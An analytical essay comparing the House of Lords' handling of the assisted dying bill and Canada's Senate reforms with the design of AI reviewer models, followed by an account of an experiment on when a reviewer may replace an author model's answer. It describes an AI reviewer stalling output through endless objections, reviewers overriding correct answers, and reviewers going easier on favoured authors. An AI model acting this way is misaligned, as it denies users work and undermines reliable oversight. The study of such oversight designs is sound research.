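Critics say that a few unelected members turned a power of delay into a veto. Humanists UK counted 617 amendments tabled by seven opponents of the bill by mid-November 2025, about two-thirds of the total at the time. A petition with over 114,000 signatures led MPs to debate the episode in June 2026, according to Humanists UK's *MPs condemn Assisted Dying Bill filibuster in the House of Lords* (2026). In the transcript, published in Parallel Parliament's *Progression of Bills through Parliament Debate* (2026), one MP quoted a social media post by Lord Moylan, who had tabled 46 amendments: "Peers are justified in blocking assisted dying bill". The MP also quoted the journalist Rod Liddle, an opponent of the bill, as writing that his "side won by cheating".

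Critics also accuse the bill's opponents of inconsistency. According to LabourList's *The fate of the assisted dying bill* (2026), many who supported blocking it had earlier argued that the Lords should not block the Conservative government's Rwanda bill, which had not been in a manifesto either.

Defenders of the Lords say that the bill was flawed and peers were doing their job. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and a leading opponent of the bill, told the Hansard Society's podcast that it lacked adequate safeguards and was poorly suited to the private member's bill procedure. He denied filibustering (talking to use up time). On the last day of debate, the Bishop of Newcastle called careful scrutiny a "moral necessity", the Church Times reported.

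The defenders also have a good constitutional argument. The lawyer Mark Elliott pointed out in *The fall of the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (Public Law for Everyone, 2026) that the Salisbury convention did not cover this bill, because it was not a manifesto promise. Lord Falconer argued in the final debate that assisted dying could never have been in a manifesto, because it is a matter of conscience. If he is right, the convention can never protect a bill of this kind, however large its majority in the Commons.

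Elliott's argument supports a right to reject the bill, a right peers never used. It is a weaker justification for letting time run out, because a few persistent members can do that without the recorded majority that a rejection needs.

The scrutiny also changed very little. Peers agreed only those three minor amendments, partly because the Lords often debate amendments in committee without voting and leave decisions to the report stage. Lord Falconer had indicated early in 2026 that he would accept changes to parts of the bill, according to the Hansard Society. But the bill never reached its report stage, so the delay prevented the improvements that would have best justified it.

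### Whether the delay changed MPs' minds

While the bill was in committee, Care Not Killing, which campaigned against it, noted that MPs could override the Lords a year later. "But would MPs still want to pass this bill?" the group asked in *The right to throw out this bill*. In September 2026 MPs rejected it by 16 votes. Defenders of the delay can fairly say that it led to a second decision with a different result. They would find it much harder to show that anything in the Lords persuaded MPs.

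The table uses the party figures collected by Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill falls*. Other counts differ slightly.

| Vote | For | Against | Labour for | Labour against | Labour MPs not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | 330 | 275 | 234 | 147 | about 20 |
| 20 June 2025 | 314 | 291 | 224 | 160 | about 20 |
| 11 September 2026 | 270 | 286 | 191 | 155 | more than 50 |

Between the last two votes on the bill, support fell by 44 and opposition fell by five. Labour accounted for 33 of the 44 lost votes. Nugent, who supports assisted dying, attributes the defeat to Labour MPs who did not vote. With the 33 lost Labour votes, the bill would have passed by 17.

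MPs who missed the vote may still have changed their minds, since an MP with doubts might rather be absent than switch sides in public. The totals also don't show individual switches. Janet Daby, a Labour MP, went from supporting the bill to opposing it, and said she had not been "entirely comfortable" with her earlier position. If other supporters did the same while some earlier opponents stayed away, the number of votes against would barely change.

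MPs had begun to move away from the bill before the Lords received it. In *Assisted dying*, Jeffery (2025) found that 56 MPs changed their vote between November 2024 and June 2025. The majority fell by 32, from 55 to 23, in less than seven months, and by another 39 over the next 15 months. Three votes on the bill are too few to establish a trend, but the majority fell faster before the Lords' delay than after it began.

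The Labour leadership had changed too. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, said in July 2026 that it would be very challenging to introduce assisted dying before palliative and social care improved (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). He did not vote because he did not want to influence the debate, but his July remarks may still have influenced it, particularly among Labour MPs who were already unsure.

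New evidence seems a weaker explanation for the changed vote. Opponents in September talked about pressure on vulnerable people, safeguards for disabled people and the difficulty of predicting whether a patient has six months to live. These objections applied equally to the text that MPs had passed in 2025.

But MPs faced a different choice the second time. In November 2024 they could vote for the principle and expect to work on the details later. In September 2026 almost any amendment in the Commons would have prevented them from overriding the Lords, so a vote for second reading was close to a vote for the final text. Ashley Dalton, a Labour MP with incurable cancer, told Macdonald that she objected to "that bill", not to the concept of assisted dying. Nugent, on the other side of the argument, also thinks the unchanged text may have helped to defeat it. If so, the delay affected the result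 through the rules for overriding the Lords, not through anything peers said.

With a margin of 16, the absences, the new leader and the unchanged text could each have made the difference.

### A deadline and a guaranteed second decision

When the Lords delay a government bill, ministers can bring it back, find time for it and pass it again. Supporters of the assisted dying bill could not count on this. Edwards got her vote because she drew a high place in a lottery. If no supporter had done so, the delay would probably have blocked the bill for that session too, without peers having to vote for that result.

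An AI reviewer could block an output in the same way without a formal veto. Suppose it can raise unlimited objections, the author model has to answer every one, and the task has a limit on time or cost. If the objections arrive faster than the answers, the task reaches its limit and the user gets nothing, though the log contains no rejection. A reviewer trained to find faults may cause this without being hostile, by continuing to find small ones.

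The designer can prevent this by setting a deadline for each hold in advance, so that new objections do not extend it, and by making the reviewer raise its most serious objections first. The designer also has to settle who decides at the deadline and leave enough time for that decision.

The September vote is a reason not to make release automatic. Under the one-month limit for British money bills, the assisted dying bill would have become law in 2025, and MPs would not have had the second vote in which they rejected it. The trouble over the unchanged text is also a reason to let the author model revise its answer during a hold.

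## The Canadian Senate: a full veto that is rarely used

The Canadian Senate's 105 members cannot vote a government out of office, but an ordinary bill cannot become law without the Senate's consent. No deadline or second vote in the Commons can replace that consent, so Canadian MPs lack the legal route around the upper house that supporters of the assisted dying bill had when it ran out of time in the Lords.

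Senators hardly ever reject bills from the Commons. *The Effect of Trudeau's New Senate Selection Process in Perspective* (Heard, 2019) tracks the 733 bills that reached the Senate from the Commons between 1997 and 2019. Of these, 588 were government bills, and senators voted down none of them. Senators last defeated government bills in the 1990s: one on abortion in 1991, one to merge several federal agencies in 1993, and one on cancelled contracts at Toronto's Pearson airport in 1996. The abortion and airport bills failed on tied votes, which count as defeats in the Senate, so their opponents did not have a majority.

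### Why senators give way

The politicians who designed the Senate in the 1860s gave it a veto but left its members unelected so that they would be reluctant to use it. George Brown feared that two elected houses would block each other and bring government to a halt. John A. Macdonald, later the first prime minister, also thought deadlock much less likely if the upper house had "no mission from the people". *Birds of a Feather?* (VandenBeukel, Cochrane and Godbout, 2021) quotes both men to show that the lack of an election was deliberate.

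Stephen Harper's Conservative government wanted to give senators fixed terms and hold "consultative elections", in which voters would name the people they wanted and the prime minister would still make the formal choice. It asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Parliament could do this without the provinces. In *Reference re Senate Reform* (2014), the judges answered that it could not, because both changes needed the agreement of at least seven provinces with half the population. The elections would have left the constitution's text on appointments unchanged, but the judges reasoned that senators who had won a vote would have a mandate to resist the Commons, making the Senate a rival to the elected house instead of a complement to it.

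Gary O'Brien, a former Clerk of the Senate, argues that the judges defined the Senate's role too narrowly and neglected other purposes that go back to before 1867. One was to represent the regions, and a senator defending a region might have good reason to resist a national majority. Noël Kinsella, then Speaker of the Senate, read the judgment more broadly. In a paper on the Senate of Canada website, he listed appointment as one of five features the judges had recognised, along with regional representation, the protection of minorities, a long view of policy and a willingness to study subjects too controversial for elected members.

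None of this legally obliges a senator to give way. As with the Salisbury convention in Britain, restraint depends on what members think is proper. Peter Harder, who managed the Trudeau government's bills in the Senate from 2016 to 2019, put the custom in writing, arguing that senators should not vote down a bill from the Commons unless they have a compelling democratic reason.

Senators are less restrained with bills that the government does not back. Of the 145 private members' bills that Heard followed, only 78 (54%) became law, compared with 94% of government bills. Senators voted down two, including a 2010 bill on climate change that opposition parties had passed against the wishes of a minority government. Most of the other failed bills ran out of time. A bill on maternity leave spent 746 days in the Senate and died there, even though a committee had approved it. Harder thought that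 such bills often had enough support to pass but faced "small but determined factions", much as the assisted dying bill did in the Lords. Government bills seldom die this way, though an income tax bill sat untouched for 313 days after October 2007.

### The new appointments, 2014 to 2016

Until 2014, most senators belonged to a party and attended its private caucus meetings, where MPs and senators discuss bills and tactics. In January that year, during a scandal over senators' expenses, Justin Trudeau, whose Liberals were then the third-largest party in the Commons, expelled all Liberal senators from the party's caucus. Most of them continued to sit together as Senate Liberals, but the party no longer told them how to vote.

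After Trudeau won the 2015 election, he set up the Independent Advisory Board for Senate Appointments, and people could apply for a seat. The board gave the prime minister five names for each vacancy, and he chose one, although its advice did not bind him. The criteria included the ability to work independently of the parties. By contrast, only 11 of the 928 senators appointed between 1867 and 2013 had joined as independents, according to Heard.

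The Senate changed quickly because Harper had left 23 seats empty. Trudeau had filled 50 by the 2019 election. His appointees formed the Independent Senators Group with senators who had left their parties. The group shares out committee seats and research money but does not tell members how to vote. By October 2018 it had a majority.

The government no longer had a caucus in the Senate. Instead, a "government representative" and two colleagues had to find the votes for each bill. According to *What Do Senate Committees Tell Us About the Post-2016 Senate?* (de Paiva and Malloy, 2025), by July 2024 the Independent Senators Group had 43 members, and two newer non-party groups, the Canadian Senators Group and the Progressive Senate Group, had 18 and 14. Only the 12 Conservatives still sat as a party. The remaining 18 seats were vacant or held by unaffiliated senators.

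### More time and more amendments

Most government bills pass through the Senate quickly, despite its reputation for patient scrutiny. Heard found that between 1997 and 2015, government bills that completed third reading spent an average of 42 days there, and 57% took 30 days or less. These figures slightly understate the scrutiny, because committees sometimes begin studying a bill before it formally arrives. They also include routine spending bills, which senators do not think it is their role to amend.

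In 2015–19 the average rose to 96 days because the new senators spent much longer on some bills, including one on access to information that took 517 days. They still let 46% of bills through in 30 days or less, about as fast as before.

The share of bills they amended rose much more sharply. Three studies measured the increase and got different figures because they counted different bills. McCallion (2022), in *From Private Influence to Public Amendment?*, counted government bills that became law, including some that started in the Senate.

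| Study | Bills counted | Share amended before the reform | Share amended, 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard | Government bills from the Commons | 7% (1997–2015) | 35% |
| Heard | The same, without spending bills | 9% (1997–2015) | 45% |
| McCallion | Government bills that became law | 7% (2011–15) | 35% |
| VandenBeukel and colleagues | All bills from the Commons | 1% (2011–15) | 22% |

The change from the years just before the reform is even larger than most of these rates suggest. From 2011 to 2015, when Conservatives controlled both houses, senators amended one of the 106 government bills that came from the Commons. From 2015 to 2019, they amended 29 of 84.

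Expelling the Liberal senators from their caucus did not produce this change by itself. McCallion found that the Senate amended one of 56 government bills in the 18 months after the expulsion. That is a poor test of whether the Liberals had become bolder, since the Conservative majority could still defeat anything they proposed. The increase came with the new members. Excluding spending bills, senators amended 27% of the government bills they passed in 2017 and 55% in 2018.

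On 28 of the 29 bills, senators accepted the Commons' reply without insisting on their amendments. The exception was C-49, a transport bill, on which they insisted on two amendments and dropped them when MPs refused again. Heard thinks even this went too far, and that the Senate should make MPs reconsider once and then accept their answer.

One case in his own data counts against such a strict limit. Senators insisted on amendments to only three government bills in the whole period. One, on animal cruelty, died in 2003 before the houses could agree. The transport bill passed without the disputed amendments. But on a government accountability bill in 2006, after private talks, MPs accepted amendments in the second round that they had refused in the first. A second round can help if people negotiate between rounds. Similarly, an AI reviewer's repeated objection is more likely to be worthwhile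 if it adds a new test result or a better explanation.

The rate fell in the next Parliament, when senators amended only two of the 31 government bills that became law between 2019 and 2021. McCallion puts little weight on this figure because committees met rarely during the pandemic. In 2023 senators again sought substantial changes, proposing 12 amendments to C-11, a bill on online streaming, and six to C-22, a bill creating a disability benefit, although the government wanted both passed quickly.

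Senators can still move fast when the government presses them. In June 2025 they passed Bill C-5, Prime Minister Mark Carney's bill to speed up large infrastructure projects, without amendment and within a week of the Commons passing it.

### The cannabis bill

Bill C-45, which legalised cannabis in 2018, was one of the reformed Senate's hardest early tests. Legalisation was a prominent Liberal election promise, and the Commons had passed the bill in November 2017. Conservative senators strongly opposed it, and several independents had doubts about parts of it.

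In February 2018 the leaders of the Senate groups agreed to hold the final vote on the cannabis bill by 7 June. The assisted dying bill had no such timetable. Five committees studied the cannabis bill, and its opponents could argue for as many changes as they liked, but they could not win by prolonging the debate. The Senate met the deadline, having spent just over six months on the bill, about twice the average for government bills in that Parliament.

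Senators sent the bill back with 46 amendments, most of them technical. A few were more ambitious:

- The bill allowed each household to grow up to four plants. The Senate wanted to let provinces ban home growing, as Quebec and Manitoba planned to do.
- It wanted to stop cannabis companies from putting their brands on items such as T-shirts and caps.
- It wanted a public register of the people who owned and ran those companies, to make it harder for organised crime to invest secretly.

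Some senators had also wanted to postpone legalisation by up to a year so that the government could consult Indigenous communities. The threat of a delay was enough to get ministers to promise in writing that they would keep working with those communities and report back, and the senators then dropped the idea.

The Commons replied within two weeks. MPs accepted most of the technical changes and rejected 13 amendments, including the three above. The government argued that letting people grow their own plants would help drive out the illegal market, and that the bill already restricted advertising enough.

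Conservative senators then moved to insist on the amendment about home growing, but lost. On 19 June the Senate accepted the Commons' version by 52 votes to 29, with two abstentions. The bill became law two days later, and legal sales began in October. The Senate usually gave way like this. VandenBeukel and colleagues found that MPs removed some or all of the Senate's changes from 14 bills in that Parliament, and that senators did not insist on those changes.

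The vote settled the dispute between the houses, but it remained unclear whether provinces could ban home growing. Quebec passed its ban anyway, and a resident challenged it in court. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the ban under the law as MPs had passed it. The senators had found a real gap in the bill, and their amendment could have closed it in 2018, avoiding five years of uncertainty. An AI author model may likewise be wrong to overrule its reviewer. If the system keeps rejected objections after the answer has gone out, the designer can later check them against what happened.

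### Whether more amendments mean better review

Senators passed 495 amendments to bills in 2015–19, compared with 11 in 2011–15, but some of the new amendments came from the government. McCallion traced 37 to the government representative's office and another 99 to senators who were sponsoring the bill and probably working with ministers. That leaves 359 from other senators, compared with three in the earlier Parliament that did not come from government senators. The new senators were also far more willing to back the opposition. The share of the official opposition's proposals that passed rose from 3% in 2011–15 to 62% after the reform.

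Part of the increase in amendments may reflect influence that senators used to exert in private. McCallion interviewed 23 current and former senators in 2019, nine of whom had sat in a governing party's caucus. Five of the nine said that they used to get bills changed in caucus, before the Senate formally received them. After Trudeau closed the Liberal caucus to senators, they had to make the same points through public amendments.

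Nobody can check this because caucus meetings are private, and the senators had an interest in saying that they used to have influence. One Conservative remembered the meetings differently, saying that dissent was unwelcome. Still, the possibility is a reason to be careful with any count of corrections. If a designer moves an AI reviewer from commenting on drafts to checking finished answers, the log will contain more corrections even if the answers are no better than before.

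Amendments also vary in importance. McCallion did not separate technical changes from substantial ones, because a technical change can have a political purpose and a substantial one often requires several technical changes. Scott Tannas, who leads the Canadian Senators Group, told de Paiva and Malloy that most amendments to government bills clarify what the government meant and that substantial ones are rare.

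The response of MPs is the nearest thing to an outside judgement of the Senate's amendments. In 2015–19 the Commons accepted at least some of the Senate's changes on 22 of the 28 amended bills that McCallion tracked between the houses. It also rejected some on 18 and rewrote some on 14. Senators were therefore often finding changes that ministers would accept but had not made earlier. The acceptances are weaker evidence that the laws improved, because ministers might accept a pointless amendment to save time or refuse a good one to avoid embarrassment.

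There is better evidence that senators looked more closely at bills that MPs had less time to debate. Governments can limit debate on a bill in the Commons through "time allocation". Heard found that senators amended half of the 46 bills limited this way in 2015–19, and six of the other 20, excluding spending bills. Governments probably limit debate on the most controversial bills, which would attract more amendments anyway. But the pattern did not begin with the new members, since the Senate also amended bills at a higher rate after limited debate under earlier Liberal governments.

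Committees do much of this work. De Paiva and Malloy interviewed six senators from all four organised groups in 2023, and all were proud of their committees. Senators largely choose which committees they sit on and often stay for years. One of the six had served on the human rights committee since 2010. MPs change committees more often and have less time to learn a subject. Nathaniel Erskine-Smith, a Liberal MP, said that suggesting an amendment to a senator could be more fruitful than proposing it himself in the Commons.

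The interviews are better evidence of how senators see their work than of its quality, and six is a small sample. Letting senators choose their committees can also leave regions unrepresented. In July 2024 the committee on Indigenous peoples had no members from Ontario or Quebec, Canada's two largest provinces. A reviewer that picks its own work may gain expertise in some areas and leave others uncovered.

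Independence also made senators more attractive to lobbyists. Registered lobbyists reported fewer than 500 contacts a year with senators between 2011 and 2016, but 1,503 in 2018–19. Without a party whip, a lobbyist could try to persuade committee members one at a time. The Senate usually adopts committee amendments by voice vote, without recording names, so the public cannot tell whether the lobbying worked. In July 2026, one of the people Morrison (2026) interviewed for the Canadian Press warned that "particular industries" could exploit senators who answer to no party and are ready to amend bills.

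On this evidence, the reform made the Senate's review more active and easier to see. The totals don't show whether the review also became better, because that depends on the content of the amendments. For example, one of the 46 amendments to the cannabis bill dealt with a problem that later reached the Supreme Court, while most of the others were minor fixes.

### Capture, shared views or deference

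The new independents amended government bills at a record rate, but they were also the government's most reliable supporters in recorded votes. VandenBeukel and colleagues measured each senator's loyalty as the share of recorded votes in which the senator sided with the government's leader or representative in the Senate. They compared 138 votes from 2011–15 with 197 from 2015–19.

| Senators | Average loyalty, 2011–15 | Average loyalty, 2015–19 |
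|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 96.5% | 21.5% |
| Liberals | 2.8% | 78.3% |
| Independent Senators Group | – | 83.4% |
| All senators appointed by Trudeau | – | 84.8% |

The governing party changed from Conservative to Liberal between the two periods, which explains why the first two rows swap. Party discipline clearly loosened, since neither side voted as uniformly after the reform as before it. But when the researchers used the votes to map how close senators were to one another, the independents landed among the Liberals, opposite the Conservatives.

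Critics see this as capture and say the senators served Trudeau because he chose them. The senators describe it as deference to an elected house. They may also have simply agreed with the government.

Heard doubts that recorded votes can settle the matter. Most Senate votes go unrecorded, and senators tend to ask for a recorded vote when they want to make a political point. The Senate amended 29 government bills in 2015–19, and 15 of them had no recorded vote on any amendment. Many of the recorded votes came at the end, on whether to accept the Commons' response. A senator who supported six amendments by voice vote, then voted to let the bill pass after MPs rejected them all, would appear completely loyal in the record. One of the independents' organisers told McCallion that members sometimes voted for bills they disliked because they expected the Conservatives to vote against and did not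 want to cause "an accidental defeat".

In 2018, when independents gained a majority, the Senate amended more than half of the bills open to amendment. That is hard to explain if the new senators were merely obedient. Captured reviewers would have left the government's bills alone, as the Conservative majority did under Harper.

Deference does not fully explain the loyalty either, since VandenBeukel and colleagues point out that senators had plenty of chances to vote against the government without challenging the authority of the Commons. Shared views probably account for part of it. Senators appointed years earlier by Jean Chrétien, also a Liberal prime minister, voted with Trudeau's government 78% of the time, even though most of them had no reason to be grateful to Trudeau after he expelled them from his caucus. The figure for Trudeau's own appointees was only seven points higher.

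Past ties to the Liberals did not clearly predict how Trudeau's Senate appointees voted. Heard searched donation and election records and found that 16 of the first 50 had given money to the Liberals or run as candidates for the party. Those 16 voted with the government slightly more often than the others, but the difference was small enough to be chance. With only about 50 people to compare, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

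A change of government would help distinguish between the explanations. Deferential senators would treat a Conservative government much as they treat a Liberal one, while senators who share Liberal views, or feel they owe the Liberals something, would resist it more. De Paiva and Malloy were still waiting for that test in 2025, and the Liberals have stayed in office since. The designer of an AI reviewer can run a similar test at any time by giving the reviewer equally faulty work from several author models, first with the names hidden and then with them shown, and checking whether it goes easier on one of them.

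### How appointment can lead to capture

Canadian senators keep their seats until the age of 75, and no prime minister can remove them as a punishment. This makes them hard to control once they are in office, so a prime minister who wants a friendly Senate has to appoint friendly people.

A shortlist from an independent board can still leave a prime minister free to fill most vacancies with allies. Suppose that a quarter of suitable candidates lean towards the government and the board picks five at random for each vacancy. The chance that at least one of the five leans that way is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. A prime minister who always chose an ally when one was available could therefore fill about three-quarters of the vacancies with allies, even though the board's process was fair and only a quarter of the candidates were allies.

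The figures from Trudeau's early years are well below that, but they moved in the same direction. Heard found Liberal ties among 27% of the senators appointed in 2016 and 2017, and 38% of those appointed in 2018 and 2019. None of the later group had similar ties to an opposition party. In 2024, according to a CBC investigation that de Paiva and Malloy cite, eight of the 12 most recent appointees had donated to the Liberals or worked with a federal or provincial Liberal party. This may be partly because Conservative supporters didn't apply, since their party never accepted the new process.

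The same thing can happen with AI reviewers without anyone intending it. A company might try several competent reviewers and keep the one that causes the fewest delays, which would tend to be the one that objects least, even to real errors. The company could reduce this risk by testing the candidates on planted errors before looking at how much they slow things down.

Late in Trudeau's time as prime minister, his office reported that he had made 95 independent appointments to the Senate, all of people the board had recommended. A later round filled the remaining vacancies in the 105-seat chamber. But the government had created the board by its own order, without changing the constitution, and a later prime minister could change the process just as easily.

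By May 2026, Mark Carney had appointed no senators since becoming prime minister in March 2025, and nine seats were empty. He said that month that he would consult the advisory board, according to Narcity's *Carney to consult committee on Senate picks* (2026). On 7 July he dropped the non-partisan criterion and named his first four senators. The Canadian Press' *Carney names his principal secretary and a Conservative MP to Senate* (2026) reported that they included Tom Pitfield, his principal secretary and a longtime Liberal strategist, and Richard Martel, a Conservative MP. The other two were a cancer researcher and an accountant.

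The government argued that the old rule shut out useful people. It wanted senators who had made "valuable contributions" in elected office or other party roles, according to Global Government Forum's *Canadian prime minister Mark Carney modernises Senate appointments*, and it also asked for more expertise in fields such as technology, finance and health care. This argument is reasonable, because former politicians know how bills work and a donation record is a poor guide to whether someone can read a bill critically. The public may also find it easier to judge an appointee with an open party history than an independent with hidden loyalties. Appointing the prime minister's closest adviser is harder to defend, because that person would be reviewing the prime minister's own bills.

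Martel's appointment shows another use of the power. He won his Quebec seat in 2025 with 34.1% of the vote, against 31% each for the Liberals and the Bloc Québécois (Bergeron-Oliver and Aiello, 2026, *PM Carney poaches Conservative MP in latest batch of Senate appointments*). Moving him to the Senate added a Conservative there but removed one from the Commons, and opened a seat the Liberals had a fair chance of winning.

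*Feds announce new members of Senate appointments advisory board* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the board had become largely dormant, with most of its places vacant. The government named almost a dozen board members on 15 July, a week after announcing the new senators. The board keeps its old structure of three federal members and two from each province or territory with a vacancy, and its advice still does not bind the prime minister. Five Senate seats remained empty after the new senators were appointed, and six more senators were due to retire by the end of 2026. Carney can therefore choose another 11 senators, more than a tenth of the Senate, under the looser rules.

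## An experiment on when an AI reviewer may replace an answer

Canada relies largely on custom to restrain its senators. A company that adds a reviewer to an AI system cannot rely on custom, but it can write limits into the software. Ali's two rules for reviewers, one broad and one narrow, show the effect of such a limit. The earlier results came from choices the models made themselves, but in the main part of the experiment Ali planted the proposals to see how reviewers treat right and wrong ones.

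An earlier study of simulated parliaments, *Why fragmented parliaments stop passing legislation* (Ali, 2026), found that a divided parliament passed 46.4% of bills when members voted individually and 0.05% when the opposition obstructed as a bloc. Ali varied the members' behaviour within a fixed institution. The AI experiment instead varies the rule and holds the reviewer's behaviour fixed.

### The task

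Each of the 96 tasks offers seven policies and describes seven simulated groups. Each group has a preferred position, and a policy suits the group less the further it lies from that position. One group has special protection, so the chosen policy must lie within a set distance of that group's position. Among the policies that meet this limit, the right choice has the smallest weighted total distance from all seven groups.

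A made-up example with three of the seven policies shows the kinds of proposal a reviewer can meet:

| Policy | Distance from the protected group (limit 5) | Total distance from all groups | If the author model proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 60 | Compliant but not the best |
| B | 4.5 | 42 | Correct |
| C | 7 | 35 | In violation |

Ali gave each reviewer every task three times, once with each kind of proposal, for 288 reviews per model. The reviewers were again Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, both small enough to run on one Apple computer. Because the proposals were planted, the experiment shows how a reviewer treats each kind but not how often an author model would produce it.

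### Two rules for the same review

The reviewer fills in a short form with how far the proposal lies from the protected group, whether that distance breaks the limit, which policy the reviewer recommends, and how far that policy lies from the group.

Under the broad rule, which Ali calls broad override, the reviewer's recommendation takes effect whenever the software can read the form. The reviewer may recommend keeping the original proposal, but nobody checks its reasons. Under the narrow rule, the evidence gate, the software compares the form with the task's data. It replaces the proposal only if the figures are right, the proposal breaks the limit and the recommended policy meets it.

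If the author model proposes C and the reviewer recommends A, both rules accept the change, because the gate checks whether the replacement complies, not whether it is the best answer. If the author model proposes B and the reviewer recommends A, broad override replaces a correct answer, while the gate keeps it. If the author model proposes A and the reviewer recommends B, broad override allows the correction and the gate blocks it.

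It therefore follows from the rules alone that, with a sound checker, the gate never spoils a correct proposal or improves a compliant one. Only an experiment can show how many spoils it prevents and how many repairs it blocks. As Bui and Mai note in *Who Should Verify?* (2026), the earlier measure of repairs minus spoils still works here if it counts only the changes the system adopts.

### What the reviewers did with a free hand

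Under broad override, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct policies with worse ones, while the gate changed none. The table covers a second set of 96 tasks, in which the models chose between portfolios of public projects. A portfolio had to stay within a budget and reach enough of a protected group, and the right choice was the one with the largest total benefit among those that met both requirements.

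| Task and reviewer | Correct proposals that broad override spoiled | Compliant proposals that it improved to the best | Violations that it changed to the best option and the gate did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen3-8B | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Policy, Mistral-Small-24B | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Portfolio, Qwen3-8B | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| Portfolio, Mistral-Small-24B | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 | 0 of 96 |

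In the policy task, there were few corrections to the best policy for the gate to block, which helps explain why its results in the last column look excellent. Ali's totals imply that Qwen moved only 10 of the 96 violating proposals to the best policy, and Mistral seven. Mistral did bring all 96 within the limit, and the gate let those changes through.

A simpler version of the policy task suggests why the reviewers did so much damage. When only one policy met the limit, broad override spoiled eight of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and five with Mistral. Both models seem to have given the protected group too much. When they acted as authors, 68 of Qwen's 74 compliant but inferior proposals were the policy closest to that group, as were 88 of Mistral's 89. Favoring the group this way gives the right answer when only one policy qualifies, but it is often wrong when several do, and it would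 lead to A in the example above. The reviewers probably made the same mistake, though Ali did not test this directly.

In the portfolio task, the gate blocked improvements worth 51.0 percentage points with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral on proposals that were compliant but not the best. Many amendments in upper houses likewise improve bills that already meet fixed requirements. The cannabis bill broke no such requirement by lacking a public register of company owners, so a Senate working under an evidence gate could not have added one.

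Broad override also led to more violations of the budget and coverage limits. Over all 288 portfolio reviews, the gate left 82 more decisions within the limits than broad override did with Qwen, and 12 more with Mistral. For a designer who cares mainly about staying within the limits, the gate was better in every comparison, even where it produced fewer of the best answers.

### Retain, replace or escalate

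The original form always asked for a recommendation, which might have nudged the reviewers towards a change. Ali therefore reran 48 of the policy tasks with explicit options. The reviewer could retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate if it could not verify the comparison, and only "replace" changed the outcome.

Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals, compared with only nine of the same 48 under the old form. But it also retained all 48 compliant proposals that were not the best, and 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, and three of its replacements broke the limit. Neither model escalated once in 144 reviews.

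Inability alone cannot explain Mistral's results. It found the best policy in 30 of the 48 tasks when the proposal was compliant but inferior, yet in those same tasks it chose a different policy every time the proposal was already the best one. It seems to have treated the request for a review as a request for a change. Putting the evidence gate behind the menu would have preserved all 48 correct proposals but blocked the 30 improvements.

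Other evidence suggests that how a review is requested affects the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models wrongly rejected correct code more often when the prompt asked them to explain their judgment and propose a correction. Asking for more detail did not reliably help in Ali's tasks either. When the form also required the total distance of the recommended policy, Mistral found the best policy in 34 of 288 reviews, up from 24, while Qwen's count fell from 23 to 17. The longer form also made 38 of Mistral's responses unreadable, so the original proposals stood, including any that broke the limit.

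A menu or an instruction works only if the model responds to it as the designer hoped. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* reports a similar weakness in a gate written into the prompt. The gate helped against disagreement stated without an argument, but it helped less when an argument was included. Ali's gate runs in ordinary code after the review, so it worked for both models.

### How the author model's accuracy changes the better rule

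Neither rule is better for every author model, because each kind of proposal favours a different one. Let *c*, *v* and *u* be the shares of proposals that are correct, in violation, and compliant but not the best. Let *C*, *V* and *U* be the gate's advantage over broad override on each kind, measured in percentage points of best final answers. Then

gate's overall advantage = *cC* + *vV* + *uU*.

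For Qwen on the portfolio task, *C* is +59.4, *V* is −2.1 and *U* is −51.0. If a weak author model gets 30% of its proposals right, breaks a limit in 20% and makes a compliant but inferior choice in 50%, the gate's advantage is 0.3 × 59.4 − 0.2 × 2.1 − 0.5 × 51.0, or −8.1 points, so broad override is better. If a stronger author model gets 70% right, with 10% breaking a limit and 20% compliant but inferior, the gate's advantage is +31.2 points.

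| Reviewer, portfolio task | Gate's advantage, author 30% right | Gate's advantage, author 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −8.1 points | +31.2 points |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −31.6 points | +10.9 points |

Compared with no review, broad override at Mistral's rates would raise the weak author from 30 right answers in 100 to at least 61. It would lower the strong author from 70 to at most 69, even if every violation ended as the best answer.

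Ali also calculated what share of proposals must be correct for the gate to be better, assuming none break a limit. On the portfolio task, the share must exceed 46.2% with Qwen as reviewer, or 68.3% with Mistral. On the policy task, where the reviewers almost never improved anything, it must exceed only 2.3% with Qwen, or 6.6% with Mistral.

The formula can be checked against the 96 policies that each model proposed for itself (the opening section gives their repairs and spoils). Qwen proposed 8 correct policies, 14 violations and 74 inferior choices, while Mistral proposed 4, 3 and 89. With the rates from the planted proposals, the formula predicts that the gate would end with about 5.5 more best answers than broad override for Qwen and two fewer for Mistral. The actual differences were six more and two fewer. The predictions are close, but this check used the same tasks and had very few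 correct proposals.

Using the formula with a different author model assumes that the reviewer's rates stay the same. They may change, because a better author's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to find. The formula also treats all wrong answers as equally bad. If a violation could injure someone and an inferior choice only wastes a little money, a designer might prefer the gate even when the sum is negative.

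### Tests on stronger models

Ali's reviewers were small, compressed models, and the tasks were artificial, with seven options and a known answer. When the models wrote the proposals, each model reviewed its own work, so author and reviewer probably shared mistakes. Using the same model for both roles can matter a great deal. In a test on olympiad mathematics, Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found that a model rejected 18 of its own 52 correct answers, while a reviewer from another family rejected one. The gate will also reliably protect proposals that should change if the designer leaves something out of the fixed requirement.

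No test on stronger models repeats Ali's design exactly, but several cover parts of it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup close to broad override. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and reviewed those solutions without running the code. The reviewer always issued the final program, though it could return the draft unchanged.

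| Author | Reviewer | Drafts right before review | Repairs | Spoils | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
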